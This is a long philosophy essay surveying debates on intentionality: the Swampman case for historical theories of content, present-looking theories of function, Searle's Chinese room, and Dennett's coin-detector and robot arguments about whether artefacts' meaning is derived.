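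The magnetic bacteria illustrate his worry. The direction of the local magnetic field explains which way a bacterium swims, and natural selection explains why it contains magnets. Adding that the bacterium represented the sediment as lying in that direction does not obviously explain anything more.

For Burge, representation begins with perceptual constancies, including those of size, shape, motion and colour. As a friend walks away down the street, their image on the retina gets smaller, but they don't appear to shrink.

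Artiga accepts that representation is as widespread as Millikan's theory implies. He argues that Burge begs the question in claiming that representation explains nothing in simple organisms, and he argues separately that it does have explanatory value. It might, for example, explain failure. A bacterium near a bar magnet dies and another in the open sea survives, because only the second was swimming towards the sediment, so only its signal was true. This explanation is reasonable, but Burge could accept all of it except the claim that the signal was true.

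Schulte accepts Burge's test and adds it to a function-based theory. On his theory, a system can produce sensory representations only if it has a constancy mechanism, and all other representations presuppose sensory ones. Functions can still determine what a state represents, but the theory does not imply that bacteria represent anything. The temperature sense might be awkward for Schulte, since the railing and the bench feel different at the same temperature. If it turned out to have no constancy mechanism, feeling that a railing is cold would not represent anything, which is hard to believe. Patrick Butlin's alternative might avoid this problem. He requires the system that uses the signal to have one process for generating behaviour and another for coordinating it with conditions in the environment.

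Constancy is a better candidate for what separates a sense from a mere detector than lawful response to a stimulus, which thermometers and magnetosomes also show. Though too strict as a requirement for every sense, constancy changes what we have to mention to explain behaviour. A reader treats a page as white by candlelight and at noon, although quite different light reaches her eyes. The two occasions have the page in common, so an explanation of why she treats them alike has to mention its surface. The local field, by contrast, is always enough to explain which way the bacterium swims. The sediment matters only when we ask why bacteria have magnets, or whether swimming that way benefited this one.

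But constancy can't be what makes a target natural. A camera with good white balance also gives similar results for the same page in different lights, because its engineers wanted it to. The bacterium's magnets have no such constancy, but natural selection may still have given them a target, whether or not they represent anything.

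## Does a natural target depend on history or on present make-up?

A natural target belongs to a system in its own right, and people often call such a target "intrinsic". The word can mean that no other mind conferred the property, or that the thing's present make-up fixes it, so that an exact copy would have it too. A stone's mass is intrinsic in both senses, but being a fossil is intrinsic only in the first. Nobody made the fossil a fossil by deciding that it was one, but a stone with the same shape and chemistry that formed by chance in the rock would not be a fossil, because no animal left it there.

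Having a selected function is like being a fossil, because it depends on the past but not on anyone's decision. (When John Searle calls intentionality intrinsic, he is mainly denying that it depends on observers.)

A target only has to be independent of other minds to stop the regress of interpretation. A historical theory could therefore explain original intentionality even if an exact copy would lack it. But many people feel that what someone is thinking now can't depend on what happened to their remote ancestors. The standard test of this intuition is to imagine a man with no past.

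### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him, made of different molecules. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

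Davidson doubted that Swampman has any thoughts. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and his word "house" means nothing, because he never learned it. What he lacks here is personal experience, and in a footnote Davidson says that he only needs time to acquire some. Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984, but she denied it beliefs because it had no evolutionary history. On theories that explain content by selected functions, the result follows in a few steps:

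- Swampman's eyes do not descend from earlier eyes, and they have not outlasted any rivals, so selection has given them no function.
- His visual states are therefore not supposed to indicate anything, and nothing in him is supposed to respond to them.
- On these theories content depends on such functions, so his visual states have no content.
- The same goes for the rest of his brain. When he goes to the fridge for milk, he doesn't believe that there is milk in it, and he isn't wrong if there is none.

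Millikan accepts all this in *On Swampkinds*. She says that if Swampman's brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Garson holds in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms* that such a double's heart pumps blood but has no mechanism for pumping.

Many people find it very hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Neander tried to weaken their confidence that he has them by explaining where that confidence comes from. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye arises without a design process, if natural selection counts as one. We are therefore used to inferring functions from appearances, and we keep doing so in an imaginary case where the inference fails. Dretske imagined a whirlwind assembling an exact copy of his Toyota. Suppose the original's fuel gauge was stuck at half full, so the copy's is stuck too. A mechanic who knew the copy's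 origin could say that its owner would like the needle to move, but it is hard to see why the needle would be supposed to move.

This works quite well for gauges, and perhaps for eyes. But someone might agree that Swampman's eyes have no function and still insist that he can see the fridge.

### Is the intuition false, or only irrelevant?

In 1996 Millikan and Neander both argued that the intuition that Swampman has beliefs is false. In 1700, people could easily imagine water that was not H2O. Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, think these people were imagining something impossible, because "water" already referred to the stuff in lakes and rivers, whose hidden nature is H2O. Similarly, if the hidden nature of a belief is a certain kind of history, a Swampman with beliefs is impossible, however easily we seem to imagine him.

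The hidden nature of water is a structure, so the comparison needs some reason to think that the hidden nature in this case is a history. Millikan argues that sciences study what she calls real kinds, groups whose members are alike for a good reason, so that we can learn about most of them by studying a few. Samples of sulphur are alike because of their inner structure. Frogs are alike because they copy their genes from a common stock and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Humans form a kind in the same way as frogs, and Swampman isn't one of them. He and Davidson have identical structures, but the kind they form has only two members.

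We can still infer that Swampman's mouth waters at the smell of food. Humans generally salivate, so Davidson probably does, and so his copy probably does. But Millikan points out that this inference depends on Swampman being a copy of Davidson. Nothing connects Swampman with humans in general, so she concludes that no science of human psychology covers him.

Richmond, in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, reports that many philosophers regard this reply as conclusive. It may be conclusive about which creatures belong in human psychology, but it is less convincing about beliefs. Chemists identify water with H2O because that structure explains what water does. The present state of Swampman's brain explains his walk to the fridge, and the same state would explain Davidson's walk equally well. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, mentions several critics who complain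 that historical theories leave content with no causal powers. Millikan's side can reply that history explains success. Davidson finds the milk because he has learned where it is, whereas Swampman's success on his first morning is an enormous fluke. So the dispute is partly about whether we talk of beliefs to explain what people do or to explain why their actions so often succeed.

Papineau instead allows that Swampman might well have beliefs. He says this wouldn't refute the theory, because Swampman is merely possible and the theory only claims that, in the actual world, intentional states are states with a certain selectional history.

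According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte objects that this concedes too much, because the theory was meant to reduce content to something else. If content could exist without selection, it would not consist in selection, just as having 79 protons would not be what makes an atom gold if a gold atom could have 80.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that Papineau's version collapses into a form of analytical functionalism, the view that "belief" simply means a state with a certain causal role. If Swampman's states would be beliefs without any selection, something else must make them beliefs, most obviously their causal role. But Davidson's states have the same causal role, so selection does not seem necessary to make them beliefs either. Papineau could reply that the role only helps us to pick out beliefs, as filling lakes helps us to pick out water. But a different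 liquid that filled lakes on another planet would not be water, so by the same reasoning Swampman's states would not be beliefs. Millikan and Neander accept that conclusion, and their position looks more stable than Papineau's, although it contradicts what most people want to say about Swampman.

### What if Swampman is conscious?

The answer is harder to accept if Swampman has experiences. Many philosophers think that a person's conscious experience at any moment depends only on their inner physical state at that moment. If so, and Davidson was having a sensation of red when the lightning struck, Swampman has one too. It presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content.

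Dretske responds by denying that experience depends only on a person's present inner state. Neander and Papineau suggest that a being could be conscious without having any states with content. Both answers are uncomfortable. On Dretske's view, Swampman might tread on a thorn and scream but feel nothing. On Neander and Papineau's view, he might look at a stick in a pond, have an experience just like Davidson's experience of a bent stick, and reach for the wrong place, yet not be wrong about anything.

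The view that present structure is always enough is also uncomfortable. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, suggests that somewhere in the universe the particles of a gas will at some point form the pattern "1+1=2" by accident. If a structure that fits the facts has a meaning however it arose, then so does this pattern. One reply in the discussion is that nothing in the gas produces or uses the pattern, whereas Swampman has a complete system of producers and consumers. This difference is real, but Millikan's producers are supposed to make signals, and on her theory Swampman's parts aren't supposed to do anything. The reply therefore needs a different account of producers, one that refers only to what Swampman's parts do or would do.

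Millikan argues that facts of that kind can't settle what Swampman's thoughts are about. Suppose Davidson's wife sets off a certain state in him, and one day in the garden her sister Elise sets it off too, though he never finds out. We want to say that the state is about Davidson's wife and that he has mistaken Elise for her, so we can't just count whatever actually sets it off. If we also count what would set it off, we have to decide which imaginary situations are relevant. A stranger in Australia who looks just like Davidson's wife would set it off if she moved to his street, and Davidson's wife would not if she wore a good enough disguise.

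The natural answer is to count only normal conditions. For Davidson, these might be conditions like those in which he learned to recognise his wife, but Swampman never learned to recognise anyone. Millikan concludes that dispositions place no limits on what his thoughts are about. That may be too strong, since a state that only teapots set off, in any conditions, would be a poor candidate for a thought about Elise. But dispositions don't seem able to determine whether a thought is about Elise or her sister without some standard for what Swampman's brain is supposed to do. Several theories of function try to provide such a standard without relying on the distant past.

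### Functions without a past

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins proposes the causal-role theory, according to which a part's function is whatever it does that helps explain some capacity of the whole system. A thermostat's strip bends and closes a circuit, which helps explain how the house stays at 20°C. A camera's sensor converts light into signals, which helps explain how the camera takes pictures. The magnets in a magnetic bacterium turn it, which helps explain how it reaches the sediment.

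But someone might want to explain many different capacities. A biologist who uses a bar magnet to collect bacteria at the top of a jar could ask how they gather there, and the explanation would involve the same internal magnets. Relative to that capacity, swimming to the top counts as a success even though it kills the bacteria.

On the simplest version of the theory, a corroded strip that no longer bends has no function, so it isn't malfunctioning. Some defenders accept this and say that biology doesn't need a concept of malfunction. Others compare the part with typical parts of the same type, or appeal to what people want from it. Valerie Hardcastle gives the example of a reflex that makes an infant's chin twitch when someone strokes its palm. The reflex seems to be an accident of wiring, but doctors use it to judge how the brain is developing, so she says its function is to indicate this.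 Garson objects in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that preferences are a poor guide to malfunction. He would prefer not to need sleep, but needing it isn't a malfunction.

On the organisational account, a part's function is what it contributes to maintaining the system that maintains it, so an investigator doesn't choose which capacity matters. The bacterium builds its magnets, which steer it to water where it can live and go on building magnets. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it, so defenders usually require a system with different parts that depend on each other. A thermostat keeps the house warm, but the house doesn't maintain the thermostat, and taking pictures doesn't maintain a camera. Neither has a function of this kind unless we count the owner who pays for repairs as part of the system, and then the function depends on her purposes.

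Malfunction is hard to explain here too, because a damaged magnet that no longer steers the cell does nothing to maintain it. Saying that the magnet fails to do what the cell needs isn't enough, because the cell needs to reach water with little oxygen, and that need alone doesn't show whether the magnets or the tail that propels the cell are at fault. Another problem is that even healthy magnets help to kill the cell when it is beside the bar magnet. We can still say that they are for steering it to safety if we count what they did for it last week, but then their function depends on history. Garson classes some versions of the organisational theory as historical.

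On Bence Nanay's modal theory, function doesn't depend on history. A trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. A heart that can't pump is malfunctioning because pumping would help. Nanay applies this to the states that immediately guide action. To pick up a cup, a person needs to represent its position, size and weight, and on his theory a state represents the weight if carrying information about the weight would contribute to fitness. So Swampman could misjudge a cup's weight despite having no history. The theory concerns organisms, so it doesn't give a thermostat or a camera a function.

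If a trait's function depends on what would be useful, the theory gives traits too many functions, because many things would be useful. It would help the bacterium if its magnets pointed to the sediment even beside a bar magnet, so the theory can count the fatal swim as the result of an error. But it would also help if the magnets pointed away from predators, and nobody thinks they are malfunctioning when they don't. Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg object that the theory implies that most Pacific Islanders, who can't digest milk as adults, have a dysfunction. Nanay replies that functions depend on what we are trying to explain. Garson answers with an imaginary geneticist who studies how humans might evolve by comparing herself with possible people whose genomes differ from hers by one mutation. Some of them would resist malaria, so relative to her interests her own lack of resistance is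 a dysfunction.

In *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini define a function as a stable contribution to the objective goals of organisms in a population. An organism can have such goals, including survival and reproduction, without wanting anything, so the bacterium's magnets have the function of steering it to the sediment. An artefact's function is its regular contribution to its users' goals. A thermostat's function is to keep people comfortable, and a camera's might be to provide pictures. In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini add that it doesn't matter how the artefact came about, so even a camera that somebody made by accident could have this function. Its target would still be a designed one, since it would depend on what the users want.

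Dong and Piccinini think that biological functions can also begin without selection. They say that when a bacterium picks up an antibiotic-resistance gene from another bacterium, resistance is the gene's function straight away. Hundertmark replied in the discussion of their post that the gene already has a history of selection, so someone who holds a historical theory can agree that resistance is its function straight away.

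| Theory | Can a part malfunction? | Thermostat or camera | Bacterium's magnets | Swampman's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-role | Only with an added standard | A function for each capacity we want to explain | The same | The same |
| Organisational | Only with an added standard | No function of its own | Steering the cell to where it can live | A function once they help to keep him alive |
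| Modal | Yes, and very often | No function | Pointing to the sediment, among much else | A function at once |
| Goal-contribution | Yes | A contribution to users' goals | Steering the cell to the sediment | Doubtful, since he belongs to no population |

### Does history come back in?

Garson argues that all the mainstream theories that claim to do without history depend on it. He requires only that a theory distinguish functions from accidents and allow for malfunction. His main argument concerns damage that affects nearly every member of a species, and he gives the real example of frogs harmed by ultraviolet radiation.

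Suppose radiation blinds 900 of the 1,000 frogs in a pond. If the function of an eye is what frogs' eyes typically do now, then seeing is no longer its function, and the 900 blind frogs have nothing wrong with them. Neander raised this kind of objection against Boorse, who defines normal functions by what is typical of a species. Boorse replied that what is typical must be judged over a long stretch of the species' past. If the pond had 1,000 new frogs in each of the previous 19 years, all with good sight, then 19,100 of the last 20,000 frogs, or 95.5 per cent, could see, so the blind frogs count as abnormal. But a lion that came into existence without ancestors would have no such past, and Boorse and other opponents of historical theories had used imaginary creatures like this to argue that functions don't need one. Causal-role theorists who compare a part with typical parts face the same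 problem.

In another theory, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter define functions by what would increase an animal's fitness in its natural habitat. They say that if the surroundings change suddenly, the old surroundings remain the natural habitat for a while. If the Arctic ice melts, a polar bear's natural habitat is still ice. Garson suspects that this is because "natural habitat" means something like the place where the species has recently thrived. He accepts that Nanay's theory doesn't depend on history, but thinks that as a result it gives an implausible account of which traits are dysfunctional.

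Dong and Piccinini respond to the problem of widespread damage by saying that a trait's function is what it does on the occasions when it contributes to the organism's goals. Few sperm fertilise an egg, but that is still their function, because it is how a sperm contributes to reproduction when it does. Likewise, lungs still have the function of supplying oxygen during an epidemic of pneumonia. Hundertmark asks whether any lungs need to be working for this to be true. If not, it is unclear why a womb doesn't have the function of releasing eggs, since it would be useful if a womb released them. If some must work, the function disappears when the last healthy lung fails. Counting the lungs of earlier generations would solve the problem, but would make function depend on history.

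A causal-role theorist might say that history matters only when we call a part abnormal, not when we explain what it does for the system. This could keep history out of the definition of a function. It doesn't help much with targets, because a target has to determine what counts as an error, and history matters for that.

Hundertmark finds the same difficulty in present-looking theories of content. Timothy Schroeder thinks that functions come from regulation by feedback, as when the body controls its temperature. On his theory, a state has content only if the system that produces it would correct it when it didn't match the world. A household thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, but nothing in it corrects the strip if corrosion makes it bend too little. A blindfolded man's visual system can't make such corrections either, so either his visual states lose their content when the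 blindfold goes on, or we have to say that the system would correct them in standard conditions. Hundertmark argues that the most plausible way to decide which conditions are standard is to appeal to design or past selection.

People who want present make-up alone to fix a natural target can therefore say that Swampman is wrong about the milk. But on the causal-role theory they have to give up either the idea that traits can malfunction or independence from an investigator's interests, and on Nanay's theory they have to accept far more malfunctions than biologists recognise. These problems seem serious because they affect real cases, such as blind frogs, whereas Swampman is imaginary.

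Defenders of history have to accept that an exact copy of a thinking person might not be thinking at first, though it may start soon afterwards. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes that content requires structures that are still present because of the kind of cause that gives them a function. A week after the lightning, Swampman's heart is still there partly because it has been pumping, and his brain has begun to keep some connections and lose others. On a theory like Garson's, which counts retention as a form of selection, some of those connections might already have functions. Such a view has to avoid giving a function to the leak in Boorse's hose, which is also still there because of what it does. It could add the organisational requirement, which the leak doesn't meet because the hose doesn't depend on it. Swampman would then start with no targets and gradually acquire them, as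 Davidson's footnote suggests, though there might be no exact moment at which he first got something wrong.

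## Is the intentionality of artefacts only borrowed from their makers?

A burglar alarm's ring means that there is an intruder only because people make and use alarms to give warning, so its intentionality is derived. Many philosophers think the same is true of anything people build, however sophisticated, and that only living minds have original intentionality. People usually cite the American philosopher John Searle for this view, although his own claim about machines is narrower.

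### Three kinds of thirst

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, compares three remarks about thirst:

- "I am thirsty", from someone who has had nothing to drink all day.
- "My lawn is thirsty", about grass that nobody has watered for a week.
- "In French, 'j'ai grand soif' means 'I am very thirsty'."

The remark about oneself literally reports a mental state, which includes a desire to drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. The remark about the lawn is a metaphor. The grass is in a condition in which a person would be thirsty, but it doesn't want anything. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and insists that it isn't a kind of intentionality. The French sentence really means something, but the same sounds might have meant something else, or nothing. The sentence's intentionality is derived from that of French speakers.

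Searle's intrinsic intentionality is close to what other philosophers call original intentionality.

A map of California really represents California, because people use it that way. But saying that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature is only a figure of speech, and so is an owner's remark that her alarm thought the cat was a burglar.

Searle argues that nobody can do without the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality. He quotes a pharmacology journal in which the gut is called "a highly intelligent organ" and praised for its ability to make decisions. If we took this literally, he thinks, we would have to say that everything in the universe has a mind, since even a dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth.

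This shows that we need to draw a line somewhere, but not where. A theory based on selected functions also excludes the stone, since no stone falls because falling helped earlier stones to survive. The gut is a harder case. Natural selection shaped it to respond to its contents, and some of its cells send signals to others, which may be enough for representation on Millikan's theory. Her defenders would have to say that a gut can represent the presence of food without being intelligent, or add a requirement that excludes guts, such as Schulte's requirement of perceptual constancy.

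### The Chinese room

Computers seem to do more than maps or thermostats. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Some researchers thought that such a program literally understood the story.

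Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand:

- He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People give him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions.
- Rules in English tell him which characters to hand back in response to which others. He identifies all of them purely by their shapes.
- He gets so good at this that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.
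- He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything that the program would make a computer do, running the program isn't enough for understanding.

The answers mean something to the people outside, who can read them. According to Searle, people talk as if machines understood things because "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality". We say an automatic door knows when to open, for example, because the door serves our purposes.

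Searle accepts that something made by people could think. He believes that brains produce intentionality through their causal powers, and that a machine with equivalent powers would have it too. He objects to the idea that a program by itself could be enough to produce intentionality.

One common reply is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this answer assumes that a person must understand whatever a system inside him understands, which defenders of the reply deny.

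The symbols a computer handles can have meaning even though they are called "formal symbols". Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, explains that "formal" describes how the computer handles the symbols, not the symbols themselves. A spreadsheet adds up a household's bills by rules that don't refer to money, but the figures still stand for pounds. This doesn't show that the meaning belongs to the spreadsheet, since the household gave the figures that meaning.

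The thought experiment is also about understanding, which may require more than intentionality. A newly hatched cuckoo surely has no idea why it rolls the other eggs out of the nest, but its perceptual state could still be about the eggs on theories such as Millikan's. Searle's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't show that the symbols in the room have no meaning of their own. Showing that would require a separate argument about where meaning comes from.

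### How much the regress proves

The regress of interpretation might seem to provide that argument, because it implies that some intentionality must be original. It is natural to suppose that thoughts have original intentionality and everything else borrows from them.

But the regress doesn't show what the source is. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa believe the source is thought, but in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) they consider an alternative. Perhaps vervet monkeys' calls meant "predator above" or "predator below" before any monkey intended to say so, and thoughts later acquired their content from signals like these. Original intentionality would then have begun with the calls. Fodor holds that symbols in the brain have meaning first, and that beliefs and desires inherit it from them.

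Horst notes that Searle's examples show that familiar symbols, such as spoken words and the symbols in computers, get their meanings from people, but not that every symbol must. Anyone who believes that some symbols get their meanings from another source ought to explain what that source is, as theories of content try to do. The regress argument therefore leaves open whether an artefact could also be a source of meaning.

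### A coin detector goes to Panama

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Fodor that they begin a discussion of misrepresentation with a vending machine that accepts a slug, a worthless disc that passes for a coin. Fodor immediately replied that the case was irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett later used the machine to argue that people's intentionality is derived too.

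A drinks machine in the United States contains a detector for quarters (25-cent coins). When someone inserts a quarter, the detector enters a state, Q, and accepts the coin. Certain slugs also put it into Q. Nothing in the mechanism makes Q mean "quarter" rather than "quarter or slug". Accepting a slug counts as a mistake only because the people who make, own and use the machine want it to take quarters.

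Now someone ships the detector to Panama. Dennett reports that the Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 came from the same metal stock as US quarters, and that standard machines couldn't tell the two apart. The detector works as before, but its new owner wants quarter-balboas, so a US quarter now counts as a slug. Suppose that in its first week it accepts 40 quarter-balboas, 3 US quarters and 2 worthless discs. It has made 5 mistakes by the Panamanian standard and 42 by the American one.

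For Dennett, the standard that applies to the first coin depends on why the detector is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it is right about its first quarter-balboa. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and Q acquires its new meaning when somebody puts the detector to use. Dennett then imagines a counter that still reads 1,435,792 from the machine's years in America, and asks whether this would make accepting the first coin a mistake, made from force of habit. He thinks we can say whatever is most useful, because no deeper fact could prove us wrong.

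Searle and Fodor could accept all this, since the detector is an artefact. The dispute begins when Dennett applies the same rules to people. He imagines someone taking Jones, who knows about horses, to a planet that instead has schmorses, which look just like horses but are a different kind of animal. When Jones sees one, is he wrong, because he believes it is a horse, or right, because he now believes it is a schmorse? Many philosophers feel there must be a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, just as there may be none about the detector.

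Saul Kripke holds that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, but he finds it bizarre to suppose that people lack direct access to what they mean by "plus". Millikan calls this sort of confidence "meaning rationalism" and rejects it. She has to, because if the content of a thought depends on its history, a person can't discover that content just by looking inward. But she can agree with Dennett that people lack this access and still hold that history often settles what a thought means.

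### A robot built to last until 2401

Dennett's other example is a machine that does far more for itself. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. A fixed building couldn't move out of the way of a new motorway, so she builds a giant robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps bargain with robots that carry other sleepers. Since she won't be awake to direct it, it must also form goals of its own. Some of these might keep it busy for a century, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

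Dennett says that his opponents must still count the robot's intentionality as derived from its role as her protector. Some of it might not even be derived on Searle's classification. Suppose that in 2290 the robot meets scavenging machines that nobody had foreseen, develops an internal state that tracks them, and hides whenever that state occurs. Nobody gave the state a meaning, so Searle could say that the robot only behaves as if it had noticed the scavengers.

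From the robot, Dennett argues as follows:

- The robot exists to preserve the sleeper, and it can form its own goals only because that ability serves her purpose.
- If this makes all its intentionality derived, however independent it becomes, the same should go for anything that owes its abilities to their usefulness for something else.
- Human bodies and brains exist because they helped to preserve genes. The biologist Richard Dawkins calls organisms "survival machines" for this reason. People can ignore the interests of their genes, but the robot could also ignore the sleeper's.
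- Human intentionality is therefore derived too.

Dennett accepts this conclusion. He says that a shopping list in someone's head is no more intrinsically about milk than one on paper, since both get their meaning from their place in a larger scheme of purposes. He thinks that if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection.

### Does natural selection have any meaning to lend?

Unlike the sleeper, who wants to live until 2401, natural selection doesn't want anything. Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, and that genes "could not be more stupid". But he points out that selection can favour a trait for one effect and not another. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm. In this sense, selection can respond to a reason without representing it. Dennett regards the lack of representation as an advantage,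 because the regress ends in a process that has no thoughts to explain.

Dennett's appeal to natural selection ends the regress, but it also undermines the claim that human intentionality is derived. If thoughts get their content from a process that isn't about anything, their intentionality doesn't come from the intentionality of anything else, which is what "original" means. Dennett could insist that selection's as-if purposes are real enough to pass on, but he would then have to explain why a stone's as-if desire to reach the centre of the earth is not. He has the beginnings of an answer, since selection favours a trait for some of its effects and not others, and nothing similar happens when a stone falls. However, the fact that selection favours hearts because they pump doesn't mean that it involves any thought about pumping.

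Fodor, a critic of evolutionary theories of content, describes the relation better in *Against Darwinism*, where he says that the step from selection to function to content amounts to "a reduction of intentionality to selection". To reduce one thing to another is to say what it consists in. Physicists reduce the heat of a kettle to the motion of its molecules, but this doesn't make the heat borrowed.

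Adams and Aizawa find four claims in Dennett's discussion:

- Humans lack original intentionality.
- Humans have only derived intentionality.
- There is no distinction between original and derived intentionality.
- There is no such thing as original intentionality.

Adams and Aizawa argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims also fit together badly, because if there is no distinction, it is hard to see what it could mean for humans to have only one of the two. They add that even if people are born with some representations, these are not representations for the genes, because genes don't use them. A gene can't consult a representation in the way the sleeper might wake up and consult the robot's map of the nearest rivers.

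Horst suggests a more modest reading of Dennett's argument, as a challenge to people who say that one thing can get its meaning from another. They need to justify their assumption that the chain stops at thoughts, and Horst says Searle hasn't done so. On this reading, Dennett isn't claiming that genes mean anything. Theories based on natural functions do offer a reason for the chain to stop at thoughts, since the functions they appeal to don't depend on anyone's thoughts.

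### Is a mind designed in the way a computer is?

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, examines whether biology supports Dennett's argument. Dennett's comparison of minds and machines works only if natural selection explains human minds in the way that a programmer's design explains a computer, and Nanay gives two reasons to doubt that it does.

One reason comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argues that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and a mutation gives one of them a useful trait. The other dies young, and the survivor has a daughter with the same trait. The daughter has it because a mutation gave it to her mother and she inherited it, and the death of her mother's sibling made no difference to that. Neander replies that selection can help to explain traits when its effects accumulate over many generations.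 Nanay claims only that Dennett relies on a controversial answer to Sober, not that Sober is right.

His other reason concerns types. If someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, this is enough to explain why that corkscrew has the function of opening bottles. But nobody selected the heart now beating in Jones's chest. Selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping, and this gives Jones's heart a function only if it belongs to the same type. Nanay considers three ways to define the type:

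- By function, so that hearts are the things with the function of pumping blood. This is circular, because the type was supposed to explain the function.
- By form. But a fish's heart differs in structure from a crocodile's, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- By descent. But an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share a line of descent, and they are not the same type of thing.

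Someone might count only recent ancestors, so that the wing and the foreleg belong to different types. Nanay objects that an eagle's eye does belong to the same type as the amphibian's, so how far back "recent" goes seems to depend on when the function changed, which makes the account circular again.

A defender of selected functions could answer by assigning an eagle's wing to the type "forelimb" instead of "wing". Its function is then whatever selection has maintained forelimbs for in that lineage over, say, the last few thousand generations. The number of generations is somewhat arbitrary, but choosing it doesn't require knowing the function. If this answer failed, the objection would count against Millikan and Neander as much as against Dennett.

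The other half of the comparison is also weaker than Nanay suggests. The detector in Panama still has its American design but no longer has its American function, so an artefact's original design can't be enough to settle what its states mean. Nanay claims only to have refuted one argument for symmetry. He says he hasn't shown that computers can't think or that their intentionality differs from ours.

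### Two senses of "derived"

Part of the trouble is that "derived" is ambiguous, as Horst points out. In the causal sense, a thing inherits its meaning from something else. By his definition, X has a meaning derivatively if and only if

- X has that meaning;
- something other than X also has it; and
- this is at least part of the cause of X's having it.

If someone who has a belief about Lincoln expresses it aloud, the words are about Lincoln because the belief is.

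In the other sense, the word "meaning" works differently for symbols and for thoughts. Horst compares this to Aristotle's remarks on the word "healthy". A healthy person is in good health, whereas healthy food helps people to be in good health. It would be confused to say that a person's health came from the health in the broccoli. Similarly, to say that the word "cat" means cats may just be to say that people use it, by convention, to refer to cats. If all talk of symbols' meanings is implicitly about interpreters, a theory that explains thoughts as symbols in the brain is circular. Horst thinks this objection could be more damaging than the causal one, but that it needs a full analysis of what symbols are.

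Neither kind of dependence follows from a thing's having been built. A couple may plan to have a child, and their intentions help to explain why she exists, but her belief that the milk is sour isn't borrowed from them. Being built shows that minds are among a thing's causes, but not that they supplied its meanings.

By Horst's causal definition, the robot's state for tracking scavengers isn't derived from the engineers, because none of them ever had a thought about scavengers. But that conclusion may be premature. The maker of a fuel gauge need not have thought that a particular tank was three-eighths full, yet the needle's meaning comes from the maker, who settled what every position would mean. If makers can pass on rules as well as particular meanings, the robot's state could be derived after all, because the engineers might have provided a place in its memory for whatever threatens the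 capsule. This is less plausible if the robot has given up its mission and is tracking the scavengers in order to join them.

A claim about what the state means is also hard to read as a claim about how someone interprets it, because nobody is awake to interpret it. The robot itself uses the state to decide when to hide, whereas a burglar alarm makes no use of its own ringing.

A different response is that it doesn't matter whether content is derived. Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, notes that Adams and Aizawa concede that derived and underived content differ only in how they arise, and he concludes that the distinction is unimportant for cognition. He may be right about cognition, since a written note to buy milk and a memory of the same errand can guide a shopper equally well. But the distinction still matters for explaining how content arose in the first place, because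 a theory that explained only the content of notes would leave the content of memories unexplained.

### Does original intentionality come from consciousness?

Searle holds that intentionality, like other mental notions, can be fully understood as mental only through its relations to consciousness. Other philosophers have developed theories on which conscious experience is the source of all original intentionality. Part of the appeal is that experience doesn't seem to need an interpreter. When Jones sees a horse, it looks to him as if a horse is there, and no further thought has to give the experience that meaning.

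On such a theory, an artefact without consciousness has no original intentionality, whatever it does. Dennett's robot could negotiate with its rivals for four hundred years without meaning anything by it. A conscious robot, however, could have original intentionality even if engineers had planned every part of it, and so could a conscious Swampman, despite his accidental origin.

So we would have to find out whether the robot is conscious, and Searle doesn't think we could do that from its behaviour alone. In his view, behaviour is evidence of other minds only because of its connection with the causal structure of other organisms. We would need to know whether the robot's workings have the relevant causal powers of a brain, and nobody yet knows which powers those are.

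The theory must also account for mental states that are not conscious. Searle acknowledges that only a tiny fraction of a person's mental states are conscious at any moment. A sleeping householder still believes that her nephew has a key. Presumably this belief is related to consciousness because she could bring it to mind when awake. This explanation is harder to apply to the unseen colour patches in the experiment by Norman, Akins and colleagues, where the visual system seems to have represented something that the viewer never experienced.

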